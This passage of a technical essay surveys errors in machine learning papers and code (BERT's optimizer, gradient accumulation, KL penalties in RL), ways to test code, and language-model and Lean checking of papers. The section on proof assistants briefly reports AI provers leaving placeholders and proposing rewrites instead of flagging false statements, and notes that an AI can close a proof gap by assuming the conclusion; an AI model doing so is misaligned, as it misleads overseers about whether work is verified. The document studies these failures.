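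The omission spread widely. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found it in Google's own code and in Hugging Face's Transformers, AllenNLP, GluonNLP, jiant, MT-DNN and FARM. Meanwhile, researchers noticed that when they fine-tuned the large version of BERT, some runs worked and others did no better than guessing, even though only the random seed differed. They mostly blamed small datasets or "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses what it had learned before. Several groups published methods for making fine-tuning more stable.

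In June 2020, two teams traced the problem to the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 50 random seeds on each of four small datasets. Without the correction, 48 percent of the runs on RTE scored below 55 percent accuracy, close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the variation between runs on all four datasets. It made no difference on MNLI, a much larger dataset, as expected, because the correction fades during training.

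*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested the other explanations for failed runs, small datasets and forgetting. When three datasets were cut to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed. Training on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken almost eliminated the failures, so the cause was too few steps rather than too few examples. As for forgetting, the failed runs had never learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near $\ln 2$, the loss a model gets by guessing between two answers.

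They also found that the correction helped BERT more than RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. This may be because RoBERTa's usual $\beta_2$ is 0.98 instead of 0.999. With that value, the extra factor never exceeds 1.6.

Mosbach and colleagues recommended restoring the correction and training for 20 passes instead of 3. On RTE, average accuracy rose from 50.9 to 67.3 percent and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.5 to 2.7. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8. The longer training accounts for part of these gains, and both teams found that it can make up for the missing correction.

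The published remedies generally helped less once the optimizer was corrected. Zhang and colleagues retested a method that pulls the parameters back towards their original values, which an earlier study had found to stabilize fine-tuning. It scored 69.6 on RTE, compared with 69.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on a large related dataset first still raised the score to 81.8, but it needs extra labeled data. The other remedies had smaller or less consistent benefits than earlier papers had reported. The methods' earlier gains seem to have come partly from compensating for the missing division.

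Hugging Face made the corrected version its default on July 11, 2019, almost a year before either paper. Anyone comparing results from before and after that date might unknowingly have been comparing two optimizers.

### Averages of averages

Gradient accumulation lets a program train on a batch too large for a GPU's memory by splitting it into mini-batches, adding up their gradients and then taking a single step. The result should be the same as for the whole batch, but in several widely used libraries it wasn't, because the code averaged the loss over the tokens in each mini-batch and then averaged those averages.

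Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a loss of 4 each and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 2 each. The loss for the whole batch is

$$\frac{10\times4 + 90\times2}{100} = 2.2,$$

but the average of the two averages is $(4+2)/2 = 3.0$. Each token in the short mini-batch counts five times as much as it should, and each token in the long one counts a little over half as much. The optimizer therefore follows the gradient of a different loss.

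The averaging is correct when all mini-batches have the same number of tokens, which may be why it lasted. In an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the scaling was wrong, and a reply defended it as the "natural extension" of averaging over a batch. In another, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a PyTorch user noticed that the loss on the first batch changed with the number of mini-batches the batch was split into, and traced the difference to averaging over sequences of different lengths.

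*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a notice from the makers of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael reproduced it by training with 16 sequences per step, split in every way from one mini-batch of 16 to sixteen mini-batches of 1. The reported loss rose with the number of mini-batches. Researchers had already found that adding up the gradients in higher precision made no difference, which counted against the rounding errors some people had suspected. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, which showed that the division was at fault.

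They also compared the trained weights with those from the unsplit batch, and the distance between the two grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased. According to the notice, the fix reduces this distance by more than a factor of ten, but the notice also puts the unavoidable rounding error at 0.0068, which would limit the reduction to about a factor of four. It does not report any effect on the trained models' performance, so its statement that the error harms "everyone's training" goes further than the evidence.

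The notice also contains a mistaken proof that the faulty method always gives a loss at least as high as the correct one. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. Swapping the two losses in the example above gives a counterexample. With 10 tokens at a loss of 2 and 90 at a loss of 4, the correct loss is 3.8, but the faulty method still gives 3.0.

Unsloth released its fix with the notice on October 15, and by October 17 it had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for the Transformers library. The corrected code sums the token losses across all mini-batches and divides once, by the total number of tokens.

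The repair had some problems too. In the thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported a loss that was much too large with accumulation on. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee asked whether users who write their own loss function now have to do the division themselves. In January 2025, Unsloth listed among its bug fixes that it had not applied the correction to one model, Llama 3.2 Vision.

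According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, a custom loss function must accept the total token count and divide by it, or the library goes back to dividing by the number of mini-batches. The count leaves out the first token of every sequence because the model never predicts it. Someone who writes a custom loss without reading this page can still get the old error.

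### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Programs have to estimate the KL penalty from outputs that they sample from the policy. For an output $y$, let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The three common estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values are noisy and often negative. The extra $r-1$ in $k_3$ averages to zero, because the average of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ under $\pi$ is the total probability of the reference policy, which is 1. So $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$, but it is never negative and is usually less noisy. The average of $k_2$ is not exactly the KL divergence, but it is close when the two policies are similar.

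Training needs the slope of the divergence as well as its value. In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "yes" half the time and the trained policy answers "yes" with probability $p = 0.9$. The true divergence is 0.368, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p)) = 2.197$. The last column below is the average slope a program gets by differentiating each estimator.

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average | Average slope |
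|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 2.197 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 4.444 |

Of the three estimators, only $k_2$ has the right slope, even though it is the only one with the wrong average. For $k_1$, the slope is $1/p$ for "yes" and $-1/(1-p)$ for "no", so the average slope is $0.9/0.9 - 0.1/0.1 = 0$. The average slope of $k_3$, 4.444, is the slope of the divergence with the two policies swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

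Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that this happens in general. The average of an estimator $k$ is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y)$, and the policy's parameters affect both factors. Its derivative therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla k(y) + \sum_y k(y)\,\nabla\pi(y).$$

Automatic differentiation treats samples as fixed once a program has drawn them. It computes the part with $\nabla k$ but omits the part that describes how changing the parameters changes which outputs appear. For $k_1$, the omitted part is the entire gradient.

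Whether this matters depends on where the program puts the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted $k_1$ from the reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm then makes outputs with a high penalty less likely, which supplies the part with $\nabla\pi$, so $k_1$ works correctly there. DeepSeek's algorithm GRPO later popularized putting $k_3$ directly into the loss. Tang and Munos found estimators used as losses in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, in GRPO's pseudocode and in work that borrowed from it. Comparing GRPO's code with its pseudocode would not have revealed the problem, because the two agree and neither computes the gradient of the penalty that researchers say they want.

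In the earlier yes/no example, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and $\beta = 0.455$, putting $k_3$ in the loss would make training settle at 82 percent "yes" instead of 90 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would settle at 95 percent instead of more than 99.99 percent. With $k_1$ in the loss, there is no penalty on average, so the policy would move to 100 percent "yes" for any $\beta$. The program's log would still show the right divergence, since the averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct.

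Tang and Munos call the effect of $k_3$ "incidental". Multiplying the extra term $r-1$ in $k_3$ by any constant does not change the average, but multiplies the strength of the penalty by that constant.

Programs usually estimate the divergence over a whole text one token at a time and add up the losses. This ignores how each token affects later ones, so even if the gradient for every token is correct, the sum is only part of the gradient for the whole text.

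In their experiments, the effect depended on how far the policy had moved. When they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at a given divergence. This makes sense for small moves, since the two slopes in the example differ by only 3 percent when the policy says "yes" 60 percent of the time. They then trained the same model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ reduced it only a little.

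*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations of estimator ($k_1$ or $k_3$) and placement (in the reward or in the loss) by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several values of $\beta$. The slopes in the table are for the yes/no example, where the correct slope is 2.197.

| Penalty | Slope in the yes/no example | Training |
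|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 2.197 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −2.247 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 4.444 | Stable |

The negative slope may help explain the collapse. In the reward, $k_3$ penalizes "no" by 2.391 and "yes" by only 0.143, so it pushes the policy further towards "yes", which is already the more likely answer, and away from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the bias and noise of the gradient. With $k_1$ in the loss, the average slope is zero but every batch still adds noise, which they think is the likely cause of the instability.

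Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward did better. With $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6.21 percent higher on mathematics and 19.06 percent higher on science questions unlike its training data. Llama's gains were 15.94 percent on mathematics and 3.65 percent on science. All four figures are relative improvements.

I don't think the correct gradient explains all of this gain. The comparison uses the same $\beta$ for both versions, and in the yes/no example $k_3$ in the loss holds the policy closer to the reference at the same $\beta$. Shah and colleagues also found that raising $\beta$ lowers the scores and that, in a separate test on code, using no penalty worked best. Part of the gain could therefore come from a weaker penalty. There is also some evidence that the correct gradient helps, since putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which gives that gradient,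 beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

Users of verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL can get the correct gradient by changing their settings to use $k_1$ in the reward. Prime-RL seems to have dropped the loss term. The correction is exact only if the samples come from the current policy. Large training runs often use samples from a slightly older policy, which biases all four combinations, although the same two remained stable in the team's tests.

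### How to test code against an equation

A finite-difference check compares the gradient in the code with one that uses only the loss itself. The tester moves one parameter $w$ up and down by a small amount $h$ and calculates

$$\frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}.$$

İrsoy and colleagues point out that a numerical gradient check would have caught the word2vec error. Suppose two context words have one-number vectors of 0.6 and 0.2, the target vector is 1 and there are no negative examples. The average of the context vectors is 0.4, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.4})$. Moving the first context vector by 0.01 in each direction shows that the loss has a slope of −0.201, but word2vec's formula gives −0.401.

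The check works best on a tiny model in high precision, with any randomness switched off. Trying a few values of $h$ helps, because the curvature of the loss distorts the result when $h$ is too large, and rounding distorts it when $h$ is too small.

Automatic differentiation has made mistakes like word2vec's less common, but programmers can still differentiate the wrong quantity. A careless finite-difference check can miss this error. If the tester samples nine "yes" answers and one "no", and reuses those samples while changing $p$, the slope of $k_1$ comes out as zero, matching the faulty code. To catch the error, the tester has to list every output and recompute its probability at each value of $p$. Computing the divergence this way at $p = 0.901$ and $p = 0.899$ gives the correct slope of 2.197.

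An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the result. Splitting a batch, adding padding or spreading the batch over several GPUs should not change the loss or the gradient. For a KL penalty, the tester can multiply the $r-1$ in $k_3$ by 2. The average gradient should stay the same, but it doubles when $k_3$ is in the loss.

With bias correction, the size of Adam's first step equals the learning rate whatever the slope, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator. A test with one parameter, one step, no warmup and no weight decay would have given a step of 3.16 times the learning rate for BERT's optimizer, which omits the correction.

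All of these tests need an example that isn't too simple, because each error disappears in some special case:

| Error | Special case in which it disappears | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW without $1/C$ | One context word | Two or more context words |
| Adam without bias correction | Thousands of steps into training | The first step |
| Average of averages | Mini-batches with equal token counts | Very different token counts |
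| $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the loss | Policy equal to the reference policy | Policy far from the reference |

The last case is easy to run into because training normally starts with the two policies equal. Hugging Face's guide to its Accelerate library has an example of the mini-batch problem. One test program splits eight numbers into four pairs and confirms that the trained weight is 2.04 with and without accumulation. Incorrectly averaging the pairs' averages would also give 2.04, because the pairs are all the same size. A second program would catch that error because it uses sequences of different lengths. It divides sixteen sequences of 1 to 16 tokens between two devices, which get 52 and 84 tokens, and its weights match those from the unsplit batch to four decimal places.

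The most thorough check is to write a second version of the calculation that is as simple as possible, even if it is slow, and compare the two on small inputs. Tang and Munos used a model with 100 possible outputs, so they could compute the exact gradient by summing over all of them. Shah and colleagues did the same for short sequences of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many came before. In 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, the average gradient was close to the exact gradient only when $k_1$ was used in the reward.

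The second version has to be written from the equations, not the existing code. Comparing Gensim's CBOW updates with those of the original word2vec program would not have revealed the missing factor, because both leave it out.

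## Checking papers with language models and proof assistants

Working through a proof, refitting a curve or testing a program against its equations can take a reader hours or days. A language model can read a whole paper for less than a dollar, and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. Both have found mistakes in published machine learning papers. When either tool finds none, how much a reader can conclude depends on how often the tool misses mistakes and on what exactly it tests.

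### What GPT-5 found in 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues built an AI checker, a language-model system that lists suspected objective mistakes in a paper. They ran it on 1,600 papers from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 to 2025). GPT-5 first looks for wrong formulas, invalid proof steps, miscalculations and contradictions, ignoring matters of judgment such as novelty. In a second pass, it rechecks each suspected mistake and discards false alarms. It also marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

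The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 99.2 percent of papers had at least one flag. Mathematics accounted for 54 percent of the flags, explanatory text for 31 percent, and tables, figures and cross-references for the rest. About 27 percent of the papers had at least one potentially substantive flag.

Some of these mistakes were serious. An ICLR 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs has a theorem that two different graphs never get the same representation, provided every function in the network gives different outputs for different inputs. The checker flagged an invalid step in the proof, and a human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false. The reviewer's counterexample uses graphs with two nodes, but one node is enough. Suppose a layer turns a feature of 0 into 1 and a feature of 1 into 0. The network pools the old and new features without recording which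 is which, so a node that starts at 0 and one that starts at 1 both produce the collection {0, 1}.

A bound in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control divides the probability density of a deterministic policy by that of a random one. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on a single action, so it has no density. This mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

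Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 percent. False alarms often came from unusual notation or from errors in reading the PDF. In one case the checker flagged a correct formula because the software had lost a square root sign. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written, to find out how many the checker missed. It found 60 percent of them, and 67 percent of the mathematical ones.

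The results are better evidence that papers contain many mistakes than that many findings are wrong, because the reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The team had selected all 60 papers for having at least one potentially substantive flag, so the share of minor mistakes is probably higher in an ordinary sample. The checker had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. The reviewers agreed about 62 of these, and also considered 24 substantive that the checker had marked as minor.

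The selection affects the 83.2 percent too. Nearly three quarters of the 2,500 papers had no potentially substantive flag, and nobody measured how many of the flags in those papers were right. If those papers contain fewer real mistakes, a larger share of their flags could be false. The reviewers had also built the checker themselves, and outside experts might have confirmed fewer flags. Missed mistakes, on the other hand, make the estimate of mistakes per paper too low. If the measured rates of false flags and missed mistakes held for all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

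Flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer files could explain part of this, especially since NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main PDF until 2024. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first 10 pages of each paper. The number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive one still rose, so appendices can't be the whole explanation for NeurIPS. They don't report the same check for ICLR or TMLR. They also estimated precision for all years combined, so an increase in false alarms could have contributed to the rise.

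The checker can also suggest corrections. For 240 confirmed mistakes, it proposed 207 fixes, and 157 were right. The abstract says it corrected 75.8 percent of the identified mistakes, but that figure is the share of proposed fixes that were right. The checker corrected 65 percent of the 240 mistakes.

### Why detection rates vary so much

In later tests, language models have found anywhere from almost none of the errors to nearly all of them, depending on the model, the instructions and the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

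In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The models had found nearly all of Litvak's first, easier set of errors, and deleting text was one way to make the test harder. The 71 percent therefore partly reflects how difficult Litvak chose to make the errors. Another language model judged which comments matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions.

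*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The planted mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units made no sense. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81 percent of all planted errors and 91 percent of the mathematical ones.

That result required a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for checking each kind of claim. When the team used a one-sentence request for a referee report instead, GPT-5.5 found 64 percent. The difference was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 11 to 51 percent with the longer prompt. Two small open models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3 percent. Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion of a paper may therefore get a much weaker check than the published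 rates suggest.

Errors of reasoning seem harder to find than errors in formulas. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system, a small model with 8 billion parameters, found only 27 percent of the errors, while a review program using a model with 397 billion parameters found 21 percent. An error counted as found only if the finished review listed it as a weakness, and in some cases the small model had noted the error while reading but left it out of the review.

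Real errors are a better test than planted ones. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 equation or proof errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and Google's tool, using the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and combines its reports on the segments, using web searches to remove invented references and theorems. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

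The 90 percent rate is impressive, but the model may have learned about some of the corrections and retractions in training, since they were public. The team was also testing its own tool and did not report a false-alarm rate for these papers.

Human reviewers are a low standard to beat. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

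### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a group wants to rely on 100 papers, and 20 of them have a serious error in the result the group needs. The group runs a checker on every paper, investigates every flag correctly and drops the papers with confirmed errors. The table shows how many bad papers would remain, based on detection rates from the tests above. Those tests used different papers and errors, so the table can't be used to rank the systems.

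| Errors detected | Example | Bad papers that remain | Share of remaining papers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Small model, reasoning errors | 14.6 | 15% |
| 60% | GPT-5 checker, planted mistakes | 8.0 | 9% |
| 81% | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 3.8 | 5% |
| 90% | Google's tool, real proof errors | 2.0 | 2% |

With the GPT-5 checker, a clean report would cut the risk from 20 to 9 percent. That reduction is worth spending less than 50 dollars, but a 9 percent risk is too high if a costly decision depends on one paper. Whatever the checker reports, checking the needed result by hand also makes sense, using a small case or a refit.

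The main burden is the time people spend investigating flags. At 4.66 flags per paper, the group has 466 to investigate, which would take 78 hours at ten minutes each. More sensitive systems can produce far more flags. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other 441 comments pointed to real problems.

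Zubeldia and colleagues did measure them, by running the systems on clean copies of the papers. Overall, most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 percent. But on the machine learning papers, 67 percent of the mathematical flags from the stronger systems counted as false, compared with 3 percent of the flags about general issues. If two thirds of mathematical flags are false, three such flags on one paper will all be false about 30 percent of the time. At the 17 percent rate that Bianchi and colleagues found, this would happen about once in 200 papers. (Both calculations treat the flags as independent.)

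The 67 percent may be too high. Software judged each mathematical flag using the mathematics module of Skepthical, a checker that Zubeldia and colleagues had built and were testing. The module relies on computer algebra and unit checks, so it might fail to confirm a valid objection about a missing assumption. The people who judged the GPT-5 flags could consider such objections, but they had a stake in the result. A group that uses these tools should expect to check every mathematical flag itself, for example by looking for a counterexample.

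Running several systems helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. In that case, multiplying the miss rates of the eleven systems that Litvak lists would give the chance that all of them miss an error, about one in 6,500. In fact, all eleven missed seven in 100, so they evidently tend to miss the same errors. Repeated runs of the same model found nothing new in Litvak's test, so a second model is probably a better use of money than a second run.

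A group can also measure how often a checker catches the kinds of errors the group cares about. It could take a paper it has already verified, plant a few mistakes, such as a dropped condition or an upper bound turned into an equality, and count how many the checker finds. This is similar to testing a fitting method on synthetic data.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

In Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. If Lean accepts a proof that has no such gaps and adds no axioms, an error in the reasoning is extremely unlikely.

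A proof assistant guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people cite. For example, Lean would accept the derivation of the best-of-n formula because the algebra is right. It could expose the mistake only if someone formalized the claim about a language model's outputs.

A theorem can also have assumptions that nothing satisfies. Suppose it assumes that a loss curves upward at least as strongly as some parabola for all parameter values, and that its slopes are bounded. The first condition makes the slopes grow without limit, so no function meets both. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that the optimizer finds the minimum in one step.

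Even a sensible, correctly formalized theorem may not describe the trained system. A regret bound for convex losses doesn't cover a neural network, and a proof about Adam doesn't cover a program that leaves out the bias correction. Proof assistants are also little help with fitted constants like those in the Chinchilla law, because the constants depend on measurements.

Language models now write much of the formal code, which makes wrong statements a practical problem. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that the AI missed in several rounds of its own review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, although the curve was not monotone and could rise above the rectangle. Lean never accepted a proof of any of the three. The AI kept leaving "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing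 proof, in the file and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

*AI4SLT* recommends having a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, looking for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality, and suspecting that the statement is false when its proof stays unfinished. The attempts to repair Adam's false theorem suggest that the same advice would help human mathematicians.

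### Errors that formalization exposed

The largest search of this kind in optimization is ProofLoom, whose analysis of SAM revealed the unstated condition about smaller noise. Wang and colleagues used language-model agents to write Lean versions of 33 algorithms and their convergence proofs, 22 of them from a textbook by Guanghui Lan. They found 28 errors or mismatches, which affected 22 of the 33 algorithms. One was the sign mistake in AMSGrad's original proof, so the method can rediscover a known error. Two others were in the first version of a preprint that Yuan, one of ProofLoom's creators, co-wrote.

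A few of the findings disprove printed results. For example, a corollary in Lan's textbook gives an upper bound of 57 on an algorithm's expected error in a case where the actual error is 68.4. The theorem behind the corollary gives a correct bound of 103, but Lan dropped a factor when substituting a particular step size.

A theorem about PAGE, a method that reduces the noise in gradients, allows any step size up to a maximum but calculates the number of steps as if the step size were always the maximum. For the loss $x^2/2$, a starting point of $x=1$ and a target expected slope of at most 0.1, the theorem implies that 100 steps are enough. But with a permitted step size of 0.001, $x$ is still $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$ after 100 steps, and the slope of this loss equals $x$. The theorem can be fixed simply by making the number of steps depend on the step size actually used.

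In other cases, the proof is about a different algorithm from the one the paper presents. MARS, an optimizer published at ICML 2025, clips a corrected gradient to a length of at most 1 before adding it to a running average. The proof of one lemma leaves out the clipping. If the average is 0, the corrected gradient is 2 and each has a weight of one half, the algorithm's new average is 0.5, while the proof uses 1. A reader who checked only the algebra could easily miss this, because the algebra is consistent with the unclipped update.

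Most of the other entries are local errors, such as a missing factor, a step that doesn't follow or an unstated assumption. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the final theorems are false in these cases. The sample is also small and comes mostly from one book, so finding errors in 22 of 33 developments doesn't mean that two thirds of optimization papers have errors.

Formalization is good at exposing missing assumptions. A language model reading a paper may not notice a missing condition, but a formal proof can't get past a step that needs it. For example, one step in the SAM proof bounds part of the average loss by a probability, which works only if no loss exceeds 1, but the paper assumes only that losses aren't negative. A constant loss of 2 breaks that step, though not the final theorem.

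An AI system can get past a gap in a proof by assuming what it was supposed to prove. ProofLoom therefore has a second agent compare each change with the original paper. In a test on 43 points where formalization had stalled, the full system proposed a faithful repair for 33 and a wrong one for 1. Without the second agent, it proposed 6 wrong repairs. Both agents are language models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors could still make a theorem differ from the one in the original paper.

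The finished code has nearly half a million lines and no "sorry", but it doesn't prove every theorem as published. For one of Lan's algorithms, it proves the bounds only under extra assumptions. Someone citing a formalization should compare its assumptions with those in the paper.

### How conferences use these checks

Conferences have started to offer authors AI checks. Before the 2026 deadline for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, its *Experimental Program* offered optional feedback from a Gemini-based tool tuned for mathematical rigor. ICML followed with a version that also examined experiments. According to Jayaram and colleagues, the two programs covered more than 4,700 submissions, and only the authors saw the reports.

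In a survey afterwards, 11.6 percent of the STOC authors and 35.4 percent of the ICML authors who answered said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One STOC author described a bug that had escaped notice for months and required seven or eight pages of new technical material. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML's rate is higher because its papers may be less rigorous. But only 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors answered, and those whose papers had problems may have been more likely to respond. Only 56 percent of STOC respondents and 65 percent of ICML respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

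Once authors have fixed everything a tool flagged, the remaining errors are mostly ones it misses, so a reviewer who runs the same tool again will learn little from a clean report. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that removing obvious mistakes can make a weak paper look stronger.

In a 2026 pilot, the AAAI conference produced a clearly labeled AI review for every main-track submission. These supplemented the human reviews, and people still decided which papers to accept.

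STOC changed its rules for 2027 for different reasons. Its *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors may be unable to answer questions about their own results. The committee also worried about the number of submissions, which it expected to rise from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences to between 1,200 and 1,600. The public list has 1,665.

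STOC limits each author to five submissions, and all submissions are public and name their authors. Because the papers are public, reviewers can use language models to check correctness without breaching confidentiality. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk that reflects their own understanding. The *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and forbid authors from using the talk to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

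The talk tests whether the authors understand the proof, but people can understand and explain a wrong proof, as Kingma and Ba presumably understood theirs about Adam. STOC still relies on reviewers to check correctness and requires proofs detailed enough for them to verify the main claims in full. Its new rules do not require an AI check or a formal proof, though the organizers are exploring private AI tools for authors and reviewers.

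## Correcting the record and how long it takes

An error can mislead people long after someone has found it. The person who finds it still has to convince the original authors and reach everyone who uses the result, and the large machine learning conferences offer little help with either.

### From finding an error to fixing it

The first step is to find the smallest case that shows the error. Reddi, Kale and Kumar needed three slopes to refute Adam's theorem, and Beirami and colleagues needed a model with two outputs to refute the best-of-n formula. For a fit, the smallest case is two sets of constants and their fitting losses on the same data, and for code it is one failing test. Any misprints should be kept out of the main argument, because authors can answer those and ignore the main error.

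The finder should then write to the authors, who may know something that outsiders can't work out. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the Chinchilla constants were wrong, but one of the original authors had to explain what caused the error. The finder may also be mistaken. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. The critics first reported that the method wasn't robust, but then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A few weeks seems a reasonable time to wait for an answer before publishing.

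The demonstration should go somewhere permanent, along with its data and code. A preprint has a date, keeps its earlier versions and turns up in a search if its title names the original paper. Forum posts are much harder to find, as the scattered evidence about Doc2Vec shows.

The original paper needs correcting too. Authors can post a new version of a preprint at any time, and should say on the first page what has changed. The procedure for correcting the published version depends on the publisher. The ACL Anthology, which hosts papers from language-processing conferences, has one of the simplest. Its page *Requesting Corrections* tells authors to open an issue on GitHub, attach the corrected PDF and summarize the changes in neutral terms for readers. The page also warns that the full conference volumes will still contain the original paper, and that the Anthology can't control what search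 engines do with the correction.

If the error is in code, every library that copied it needs a patch. BERT's incomplete optimizer was in at least seven codebases. Each patch should come with a test that fails on the old code, and the release notes should say that results may change, so that people can tell which of their experiments came before the fix.

The last step is to write to the people whose results depend on the mistaken one, ideally with their own numbers corrected. People seem to skip this step more often than any other. For example, the works that used the faulty Chinchilla constants still seem to be uncorrected.

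### The dates

The correction lag is the time from a result's first publication to the first public demonstration that it is wrong. The lags in the table are approximate, and a dash means no date is known.

| Result | First publication | First public doubt | Demonstration | Correction lag | Peer-reviewed correction | Fix in the source or a library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's convergence theorem | Dec 2014 | 2017 | Late 2017 | 3 years | 2018 | — |
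| AMSGrad's proof | Late 2017 | — | Apr 2019 | 1½ years | 2019 | Apr 2019 |
| Best-of-n formula | Sep 2020 | — | Jan 2024 | 3 years | 2025 | — |
| Kaplan's scaling law | Jan 2020 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 (causes: Jun 2024) | 2 years | 2022 | — |
| Chinchilla's third method | Mar 2022 | — | Apr 2024 | 2 years | — | — |
| Parabola method | Mar 2022 | — | 2026 | 4 years | — | — |
| SAM's main theorem | 2020 | — | 2026 | 5 to 6 years | — | — |
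| word2vec's CBOW code | 2013 | Before 2020 | Dec 2020 | 7 years | 2021 | — |
| BERT's optimizer | Late 2018 | By Jul 2019 | Jun 2020 | 1½ years | 2021 | Jul 2019 |
| Averaging in gradient accumulation | — | 2021 | Oct 2024 | At least 3 years | — | Oct 2024 |
| KL penalty in GRPO's loss | Feb 2024 | — | Jun 2025 | 1½ years | — | — |
| Doc2Vec's error rate | May 2014 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2014 | 7 months | 2015 | — |
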